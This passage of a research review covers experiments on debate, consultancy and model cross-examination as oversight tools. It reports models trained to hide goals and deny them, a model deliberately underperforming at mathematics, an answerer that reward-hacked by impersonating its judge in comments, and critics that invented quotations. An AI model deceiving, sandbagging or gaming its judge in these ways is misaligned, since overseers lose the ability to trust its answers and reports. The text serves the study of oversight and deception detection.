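Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4 judged consultancies in which the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 was the consultant. Sonnet 4 had already learned many of the facts, and its accuracy was 84.4% before the consultancies but only 76.6% afterward. The consultant fairly often persuaded it to abandon a correct answer.

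The researchers also told the judge to hold a true or false general belief about each subject, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. Consultancy and debate then had opposite effects.

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

Consultancy moved both groups towards 50%, as one would expect if the judge tended to believe whichever answer the consultant was defending. Debate pushed each group further towards its initial belief. A judge who hears two arguments can choose the one it already agrees with. This looks like confirmation bias, but the judge may just have been following its instructions, which told it to argue from its assigned perspective and also to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough.

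The human judges became more confident after consultancies but not more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident in every condition, even where its accuracy improved.

Other models judged only debates, and their results varied. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. With assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they have to give up a belief. This would also explain why models did better in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where they could not have known the hidden story. Debate raised their accuracy there to 76%, compared with 54% for consultancy and 48% with no expert.

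Panels of model judges were useful only if the judges differed. Groups of seven judges, drawn from several models and given different personal backgrounds, raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing a debate they had read. Groups consisting only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. In groups of three copies, a judge who alone was right switched to the others' answer 26% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong switched only 18% of the time.

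## Experiments in which one model questions another

Researchers can have one model question another thousands of times and compare every verdict with a known answer. In the earliest experiments, they looked for contradictions, or for signs in later replies that the model being questioned had lied.

### Two methods from 2023

The cross-examination in *LM vs LM* has three stages:

1. The examining model receives a claim that another model has made, and writes questions to test it. The other model answers them.
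2. The examiner reads the answers and asks follow-up questions until it has no more or has taken five turns.
3. It declares the claim correct or incorrect.

In one example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the model answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim. The contradiction comes partly from the wording, since Hera was the goddess of marriage.

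The researchers tested the method on claims that ChatGPT and two other models made when answering four sets of factual questions. The examiner caught over 70% of the false claims, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of its false claims.

On one set of trivia questions, 77% of ChatGPT's claims were correct. An examiner that caught exactly 70% of the false claims, and was right in 80% of its rejections, would accept 30% of false claims and 95% of true ones. It would therefore be about 3.2 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one (the likelihood ratio), so its acceptance would raise a judge's confidence in a claim from 77% to 91%. ChatGPT also did well as its own examiner, so the examiner did not need to know more than the answerer.

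In the same year, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to detect deliberate lies with questions that had nothing to do with the lie. *Did you lie?* describes a version with these steps:

1. Researchers tell a model to lie or to be honest, and ask it a question whose answer it knows.
2. They then ask it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.
3. For each one, they record how much more probable the model makes "yes" than "no".
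4. They fit a statistical formula that distinguishes the pattern after a lie from the pattern after an honest answer.

Follow-up questions can expose a lie only if lying changes how the model answers them. Pacchiardi and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.76 for lies told in pursuit of a goal. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would give 0.5.

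*Did you lie?* tested the method on models trained to lie. Such tests are hard to set up, because a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, and then it isn't lying. The researchers therefore built 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One learned to believe that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when the user asked about their gender, it said it had no information.

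The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Asking the unrelated questions gave 85% when the original models were told to lie, but 50%, the same as guessing, on the models trained to lie. It also gave close to 50% on a model that was told, but not trained, to keep its belief about the user's gender secret. The pattern the formula had learned from lies about science questions did not carry over to this kind of lie.

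### Why repeated questions miss a stable false belief

*LM vs LM* caught the Hera claim because the model gave a different answer when asked again, but many false answers don't change. *Trust but Verify* compares several methods for deciding which of a model's answers to trust. It tests them on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question eight times.

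The model's most common answer was right on 165 questions and wrong on 33. All eight of its answers agreed on 130 of the questions it got right and 12 of those it got wrong. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence, since it was about 2.2 times as likely when the answer was right, but more than a third of the wrong answers were also unanimous.

Another method was to trust an answer if it stayed the same after the model criticised its own work and tried again. This happened with 93% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio was only 1.02.

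Asking more often would not solve the problem. Like the surgeon who misread the scan, a model with a sincere false belief will probably repeat it however the question is worded, and a separate copy will agree because it learned from the same data. A consistency question exposes a false belief only if it leads the model to state another belief that conflicts with the false one. A judge needs evidence from outside the model to catch a false belief that fits everything else the model says.

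### Letting the consultant choose its answer

The human judges in the previous section mostly questioned consultants who had to defend an assigned answer. Kenton and colleagues instead used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the consultant and either the same model or a weaker one as the judge. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. In some tasks only the consultant could read a relevant text, while in others, such as mathematics and logic, both models had the same information.

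Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy on every task. But on the tasks without a hidden text, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone, so consultancy probably didn't help them.

These consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues credit this design to Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024). Letting the consultant choose changes how often it is wrong, which affects the judge's measured accuracy. For example, using invented numbers, a judge who accepts 80% of true answers and 60% of false ones would be right 60% of the time if half the answers were false, but 80% of the time if none were.

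| Policy | Accuracy if the consultant is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Question the consultant and follow the judge's verdict | 60% | 76% |
| Accept everything | 50% | 90% |

The judge tells true answers from false ones equally well in both columns. But in the second column, 18 of every 22 answers the judge rejects are true, so questioning lowers accuracy, as it did for the patient in the first section.

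One of the researchers who ran the earlier debate experiments defended the even split in a reply to Roger's essay. If a model is 90% accurate, a judge can simply defer to it, and differences between methods of questioning become hard to see. An even split is therefore a good way to measure what questioning adds, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary model that tries to answer correctly would mislead a judge.

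When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, the judges accepted its wrong choices about as often as its right ones (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so any accuracy came from the consultant's choices and not from the questioning. This is one of the few tests that resemble questioning an honest but mistaken expert, since nobody told the consultant to defend a false answer. When a second model argued for the other answer, the judges did slightly worse if the first model had chosen correctly and much better if it had chosen wrongly.

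Roger argues that open consultancy could still work if developers reward the consultant for convincing the judge. If true answers are easier to defend, the consultant will learn to choose them even if it has no other incentive to be truthful. In one of his examples, the consultant supports its answer with quotations, but the judge understands only the Spanish ones. A Spanish quotation for the true answer convinces the judge completely, and anything else leaves the judge undecided. If the consultant has no information about which languages the judge reads, it does best by always defending the true answer.

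Another commenter replied that a non-expert might find a false answer just as convincing. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. When the false answer is more convincing, a scheming consultant would choose it every time, rather than half the time as with a coin toss. Kenton and colleagues did not train their consultants, so their results don't settle the matter.

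### Prover-Verifier Deliberation

The main method in *Trust but Verify*, called Prover-Verifier Deliberation, has one model question another to decide which of its answers to trust:

1. The answerer, or prover, picks an answer and supports it with three to five small claims that someone could check separately.
2. The judge, or verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the claim it finds most suspicious.
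3. After a challenge, the answerer defends that claim or changes its answer, and the judge decides again. If the judge has reached no verdict after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

The method treats an answer as reliable only if the judge accepts it and the answerer has never changed it, because a change suggests that the answerer was unsure.

In one exchange, Sonnet 4.6 has to choose the best way to develop a quick test for a retrovirus, a virus whose genes are made of RNA. It correctly chooses to copy the RNA into DNA, sequence the DNA, and build a test that detects the virus's genetic material. The judge, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, objects that some machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet concedes this but says that copying it first is the standard clinical method, and Haiku accepts. Haiku had found a real overstatement, but it had only Sonnet's word for what clinics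 do, and the acceptance theorems of Zhang and colleagues require a different kind of check.

Zhang and colleagues count how many correct and how many incorrect first answers the judges accepted unchanged. The table also includes Humanity's Last Exam, a harder expert test from which they used 513 multiple-choice questions.

| Answerer and judge | Questions | False answers accepted | True answers accepted | Right before questioning | Right among those accepted |
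|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 101 of 151 (66.9%) | 76% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 83 of 153 (54.2%) | 77% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 109 of 190 (57.4%) | 96% | 97% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 24 of 96 (25.0%) | 19% | 15% |
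| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (36.9%) | 158 of 215 (73.5%) | 42% | 59% |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku was 4.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as an incorrect one. GPT-5.4-mini accepted fewer incorrect answers but rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Accuracy among accepted answers can mislead. For the Gemini pair it was 97%, but 96% of the answers were correct before any questioning.

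These rates are not very stable. *Trust but Verify* also reports a run with Sonnet and Haiku in which Haiku accepted 77% of all answers unchanged, and only 84% of those were right.

It is also unclear how much the questions contributed, because the judge could accept an answer without asking anything. The researchers tried a version in which Haiku had to challenge at least one claim first. With this requirement, accuracy among accepted answers rose from 84% to 90% in one set of runs but fell from 94% to 91% in another.

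Weaker judges seem to catch some kinds of mistakes more easily than others. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 16% of the chemistry answers, and all of those were right. The researchers suggest that many chemistry errors are faulty steps, such as a wrong sign, which a judge can find by asking how one step follows from the last. If the answerer reasons correctly from a false fact, the judge has to know something about the subject to catch the mistake.

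This method also caught mistakes that repetition missed. In the version with a compulsory challenge, Haiku refused to accept 8 of the 12 wrong answers that Sonnet had given all eight times it was asked. Haiku accepted 13 wrong answers, but Sonnet had been inconsistent on nine of them. Answers that passed both tests were right 96% of the time, but they covered only 54% of the questions.

### Deliberate lies and harder questions

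In all of those runs, Sonnet was trying to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues also gave it the correct answers to the GPQA Diamond questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku, which was not told about this, accepted 12 of the 198 false answers (6.1%). In a second test, they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

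Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes (14.9%) than of its lies, but this does not show that lies are easier to catch. Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions it found hard, while its lies covered all 198 questions, including easy ones where Haiku may have known the answer. Sonnet was also following a brief instruction to deceive, and a model that had practised against Haiku might do much better.

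On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones. The likelihood ratio was 0.78, so its acceptance was, if anything, a reason to trust an answer less, although the difference could be due to chance. *Trust but Verify* suggests this may be because Haiku challenges claims that it partly understands and accepts those that it cannot assess at all. A patient could make the same mistake by questioning her surgeon closely about the hospital stay, which she understands, and accepting his reading of the scan without question.

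With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro judging, the results on the same questions were better, with a likelihood ratio of 2. This may be because Gemini 3.1 Pro is a more knowledgeable judge, but the answerer changed too, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Even with this pair, 41% of the accepted answers were wrong.

A judge cannot tell from the conversation which of these situations it is in. *Trust but Verify* says that the failure is visible without known answers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that measuring it requires knowing which answers were right. Before relying on a model judge, a user should therefore test it on questions with known answers, from the same field and of similar difficulty.

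### Direct honesty questions

A model that lies can also deny it when asked. But researchers who run the model themselves can examine its activations, the large sets of internal numbers it produces as it processes text. They can train a small program, called a probe, to find patterns in these numbers.

In *Did you lie?*, researchers asked models which country a famous city is in. They told each model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked, "Did you lie in the last message?", and trained a probe on the activations at the point where the model answered yes or no.

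The probe's balanced accuracy was 81% on lies that the original models told under instruction and 65% on the models trained to lie. When the researchers told a model to hide its belief about the user's gender, without training it to do so, the probe scored 85%, so the training itself seems to have made the probe less accurate. Other wordings, such as "Were you being honest with that response?", scored about three percentage points lower on average, but higher for some models.

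Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with a larger and more varied set of training examples. They tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from *Did you lie?*. After each denial they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and wrote the model's reply themselves, once as "yes" and once as "no". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies to measure how suspicious the denial was.

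For five of the eight models, the AUC was between 0.90 and nearly 1. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The researchers excluded cases where another model disagreed with the label after reading the written reasoning, so borderline cases might be harder.

The probe may not have been necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as replies to the question. These worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.91 for both methods. A direct honesty question can therefore be informative even when the model denies everything, but only to a judge who can see these probabilities as well as the reply.

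In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With customers on a free plan, it behaved like the original model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free customers the model may, in a sense, believe that it has no such goal. If so, asking whether it is being honest would fail because the model, like a mistaken surgeon, believes its answer.

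False alarms are another concern. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that false alarms became much more common when a probe's training examples differed from the material it was applied to.

### Testing what an explanation implies

A judge can also ask for the reasons behind an answer and then ask whether the answer would change if the facts were different, as interviewers do in the critical decision method. If a surgeon says he must operate because a stone is blocking the bile duct, the patient can ask whether he would still operate if the duct were clear. If he says yes, the blockage was not his only reason.

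Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps a judge predict its answers to related questions. The judge saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer an altered version, both with and without the explanation. For example, if the original question was "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", the altered version might be about a sports car.

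Explanations helped both people and model judges. They raised a weaker model judge's score by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger judge gained less partly because it already did better without explanations. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. Some of the improvement may come from judges guessing more often, since they could instead say that the answer gave no basis for a prediction. On one type of follow-up, the weaker judge scored only 41% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

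The kind of follow-up also mattered. Replacing a key term with a related one worked well for the weaker judge, and changing a quantity, for example from "all birds" to "some birds", worked well for the stronger one. Hong and Roth also looked at a common mistake, in which the judge assumes the model will answer the follow-up the same way as the original question. Similarly, a patient who expects her surgeon to recommend the operation whatever the facts would not notice when his reply contradicted his explanation.

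Hong and Roth measured whether judges could predict a model's answers, not whether those answers were true. A reply that contradicts the explanation suggests the explanation was incomplete or invented, so questioning can help detect dishonest reasons. But a surgeon who sincerely misread the scan will say he would not operate if the duct were clear, as his explanation implies. The patient then knows the surgeon's recommendation depends on the scan, and can ask a second doctor to read it.

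## Training models to ask better questions

A developer can train a model to ask better questions by rewarding the questions that turn out well. The usual method repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several candidate questions at the same point in a conversation.
2. An answerer replies to each one.
3. A program scores what happens next, for example whether the judge reaches the right verdict.
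4. Training makes the model more likely to ask questions like those that scored well.

The score used in training determines which questions the model learns to ask. Suppose a surgeon's recommendation is wrong and the patient starts with 50% confidence in it. One question gets a smooth reply that raises her confidence to 90%, and another gets a reply that lowers it to 20%. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, ignoring the penalty for each question, the first scores −3.32 and the second −0.32, so training would favour the second. A score based on how certain the patient became would favour the first. Michael and colleagues' rule is better, but to use it the trainer has to know whether each training claim is true.

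STaR-GATE, an early example of this kind of training developed by Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues in 2024, rewards a model for asking useful clarifying questions. People seldom have a reason to lie when they clarify their own requests, so the method doesn't prepare a model to question someone dishonest.

### Learning from a helpful teacher

Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Students*, trained small "student" models to question a larger "teacher" model about mathematics and programming problems. They chose problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually couldn't. The student could ask five questions, and the teacher had instructions to help without giving away the answer. The training method, ODQS, works like this:

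1. At each turn, the student or a more capable "peer" model proposes several questions.
2. The teacher replies to each one separately.
3. After each reply, the student makes several attempts at the original problem, and the method estimates the chance that at least one is right.
4. The conversation continues from the question with the highest score, and the method records the others as rejected.
5. The student learns to imitate the best questions, and then to prefer them to the rejected ones.

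No human rates the questions. The table shows how often one student, Mistral-7B, solved a mathematics problem in at least one of five attempts. In every version except the first, the student also had to plan before asking, and the teacher gave feedback on a first attempt.

| Version | After 1 question | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questioning | 25% | 65% | 84% | 91% |
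| Planning and feedback, no training | 49% | 75% | 87% | 91% |
| Trained on its own candidate questions | 69% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Trained on the peer's candidate questions | 80% | 92% | 94% | 95% |

The largest gain that Ambati and colleagues report, 54.7 percentage points, is the difference between the first and last rows after one question. Planning and feedback added 24 of those points, and training added the other 30.7. After five questions, training added only about five points. It mainly helped the student reach a similar result with fewer questions, which would still matter to a judge with time for only one or two. For the other student, Qwen2.5-7B, training made no significant difference on programming problems.

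Some of the benefit may come from writing the question rather than from the teacher's reply. In one problem, Susan has three dozen roses, gives half away and later throws out some wilted ones. The untrained student began by asking whether three dozen means 36. The trained student wrote out the steps of the problem and asked the teacher to confirm that it had understood them. The student's attempts at a problem could contain only a final answer, so its questions gave it a place to work through the steps. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B improved almost as much by questioning a copy of itself as by questioning a teacher ten times its size. On programming problems, the teacher's ability did matter, and weak teachers made the student worse.

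The teacher in these experiments was honest and usually right, and the reward measured whether the student could solve the problem after the teacher answered. "Have I understood this correctly?" is a good question for such a teacher, but it wouldn't expose a dishonest surgeon, who would just say yes.

### Critical questions about papers

Scientists who review a paper before publication have to ask questions that expose its weaknesses. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) first tried to teach a model to do this by imitation. They collected about 15,500 reviewer questions from a machine-learning conference and trained a small model on most of them. The model learned the reviewers' tone but little else. Its average score rose from 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3.

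A question gets one point on this scale if answering it takes real thought, another if it draws on specific evidence in the paper, and a third if it is about the work the paper reports. "What if we increase the depth of the neural network?" doesn't get the third point because a reviewer could ask it about almost any paper in the field.

Sharma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. They had experts rate 572 questions and trained a second model to predict the ratings, which it did correctly 72% of the time on average. They used the predicted ratings as the reward. The small model's score rose to 0.17, and a larger model reached 0.55, compared with 0.28 for a similar model without this training.

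Those scores come from the same predictor that supplied the reward, so a model could have raised them by exploiting the predictor's mistakes. Human experts gave the larger trained model's questions 0.66, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (0.60) but less than those from OpenAI's o3 (0.80). Questions by human reviewers scored 1.57.

Training rewarded the model for asking questions that matched human taste, so a thoughtful question about a sound paper could receive as high a reward as one that uncovered a fatal error. Nobody answered the questions during training, so the reward didn't depend on whether answers were honest, and the model got no practice in following up evasive replies.

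### Questions of the right difficulty

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for writing mathematics questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. The questioner puts four practice questions to two other models, sees a summary of each reply and then writes a final question. It succeeds if exactly one of the two models answers correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five questioners tested, succeeded 44.9% of the time.

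The researchers also trained a small questioner, Qwen3.5-4B. Its reward was 1 if exactly one model answered correctly, 0.2 if both did, and -0.2 if neither did, with small adjustments for format and variety. Its success rate rose in all three training runs. Its average accuracy also improved slightly on three of four mathematics tests, though training never rewarded it for correct answers.

A question that able answerers get right and weak ones get wrong would make a good seed question. But Pratt and colleagues rewarded the questioner regardless of which model was right, so it also earned the reward when the weaker model was right and the stronger one was wrong. During training, the questioner's own answer served as the answer key, so the reward could be wrong whenever the questioner was. Both answerers were trying their best and the reward measured difficulty, so these questions, like other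 seed questions, would test competence and not honesty.

### Questions that reveal a skill

Some people boast about their skills and others don't mention them. In *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation*, Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026) cite a LinkedIn report that women in the United States list 11% fewer skills than men with similar jobs and experience. Du and colleagues trained a system to find out whether a person has a skill without making everyone describe themselves in the same style.

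One part of the system chooses the next question from a list that people wrote in advance. The other estimates the probability p that the person has the skill. The two parts train together, and the reward for a question depends on how certain the estimate is a few questions later:

certainty = 2 × |p − 0.5|

This measure of certainty is zero when p is 50% and 0.8 when p is 10% or 90%. The estimator learns from the true answers, so its certainty is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy if the people it is later used with behave like those in training.

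Du and colleagues tested the system on people simulated by a language model, a fifth of whom had the skill being tested, leadership. The system read each person's self-description and asked two "questions", each of which added another skill to the person's profile and had the language model rewrite the self-description. Accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 80% for always saying that the person lacked the skill, and it reached 100% after a correction that stops the system's errors from depending on personality.

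All the simulated people were truthful. A dishonest applicant could push p close to 100% by describing leadership the way a real leader would, and the question that prompted the description would earn almost the full reward. If the training had included such applicants, the estimator could have learned to be less certain about claims that are easy to fake.

| Research | Who replied | Honest? | What the reward measured |
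|---|---|---|---|
| Ambati and colleagues | A stronger model acting as teacher | Yes | Usefulness |
| Sharma and colleagues | Nobody | Does not apply | Human taste |
| Pratt and colleagues | Two models solving problems | Yes | Difficulty |
| Du and colleagues | Simulated job-seekers | Yes | Certainty, from an estimator trained on the truth |

A brief search found no study that trains a questioner against deceptive answerers, though one may exist. Judges without such training may gain little from asking questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) briefly mentions a preliminary experiment in which letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on its accuracy.

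### Training the answerer instead

Developers can also train the answerer to give answers that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) tries to tell which are correct. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2024 version in which Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained provers to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. A surgeon trained this way would explain his diagnosis in steps that his patient could follow, which would make it easier for her to choose a local check.

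As Elasky and colleagues point out, this training aims at clear reasoning, not true conclusions. An explanation can be clear and still be wrong because it starts from a misread scan.

Another approach is to train the answerer to confess when questioned. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) compares a model's replies before and after such training when an interrogator asks about a hidden objective. The original model almost always denied having one, while the trained model often refused to give details but admitted that it had one. This makes a direct honesty question more informative, but only if the model's developer has trained it this way.

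### Learning to fool the judge

An answerer trained to win a judge's approval may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this on mathematics problems. The answerer was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the answerer's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

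The answerer's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments it added to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

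The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, which argued that the solution was wrong and received the remaining share of the votes. The answerer's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training it directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak as training continued, which matters more because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

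An older experiment supports the same conclusion. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a single consultant to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

But critics also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues had told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these critics rarely did so by the end of training, because they got no reward for agreeing with the answerer. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, critics invented quotations from the solutions they were attacking. Letting the answerer reply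 partly compensated for the weaker judge.

Kenton and colleagues also came close to training a questioner to reveal the truth. They used the correct answers to train critics. When they rewarded the critic for saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. A questioner rewarded according to a judge's verdict could have the same problem, because it gets no reward for drawing out a revealing reply if the judge ignores that reply.

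Critics without such training helped some judges but not others. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, adding a critic lowered the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic.

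### How to test a trained questioner

None of these studies shows whether training would help a judge question a dishonest expert. Researchers could find out with a test like this:

1. They collect claims whose truth they can establish but the judge cannot. Some answerers choose and defend their own answers, which produces honest answers that are right and others that are mistaken. Other answerers must defend claims that they know to be false.
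2. They train the questioner on some answerers and subjects, then test it on different ones.
3. They give every questioning policy the same number of questions and the same word limit. The same judge reads each conversation and decides whether to accept the claim.
4. They report the true acceptance rate, and separate false acceptance rates for mistaken and dishonest answerers.
5. They stop training the questioner, train new answerers to convince the judge despite its questions, and measure all the rates again.

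Some of the assigned claims should be true, and the answerers defending them should get the same instructions to be persuasive. Otherwise the questioner and judge might learn only to recognise the style of a model that has been told to lie, such as the hedging that gave away the guilty agent in the festival game. Using unfamiliar answerers and subjects also helps prevent this.

Using the same judge throughout lets researchers separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the judge's skill. They should also run the test with an untrained questioner and with no questions at all, since a judge may recognise some false claims without help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of false claims the judge accepts, they would need about 290 false claims for each questioning policy, or fewer if they tested every policy on the same claims.

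In the fifth step, the dishonest answerers must not be able to switch to telling the truth. Kenton and colleagues told some answerers to give wrong answers, but during training these models learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because correct solutions won more easily. That would be good in a product, but here it would leave the questioner with no dishonest answerers to detect. Honest answerers should also be able to adapt, because they might learn to give replies that are easier to check, which would raise the true acceptance rate.

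Adaptation may also differ between subjects. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines models trained against a lie detector. Whether they become more deceptive depends on the detector's error rates, and the rates at which this happens probably vary with the data. Researchers should therefore repeat the fifth step in several subjects.

The invented results below show why the test needs all these measurements.

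| Questioner | True acceptance | False acceptance, mistaken | False acceptance, dishonest | False acceptance, dishonest after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Trained | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% |

Before the dishonest answerers adapt, the judge is 4 times as likely to accept a true claim as a lie with the trained questioner, and 1.6 times as likely with the untrained one. After they adapt, both ratios are 1.33, assuming the judge still accepts true claims at the same rate, so the training no longer helps. The training never helped with honest mistakes, and an average over all false claims would have hidden this.
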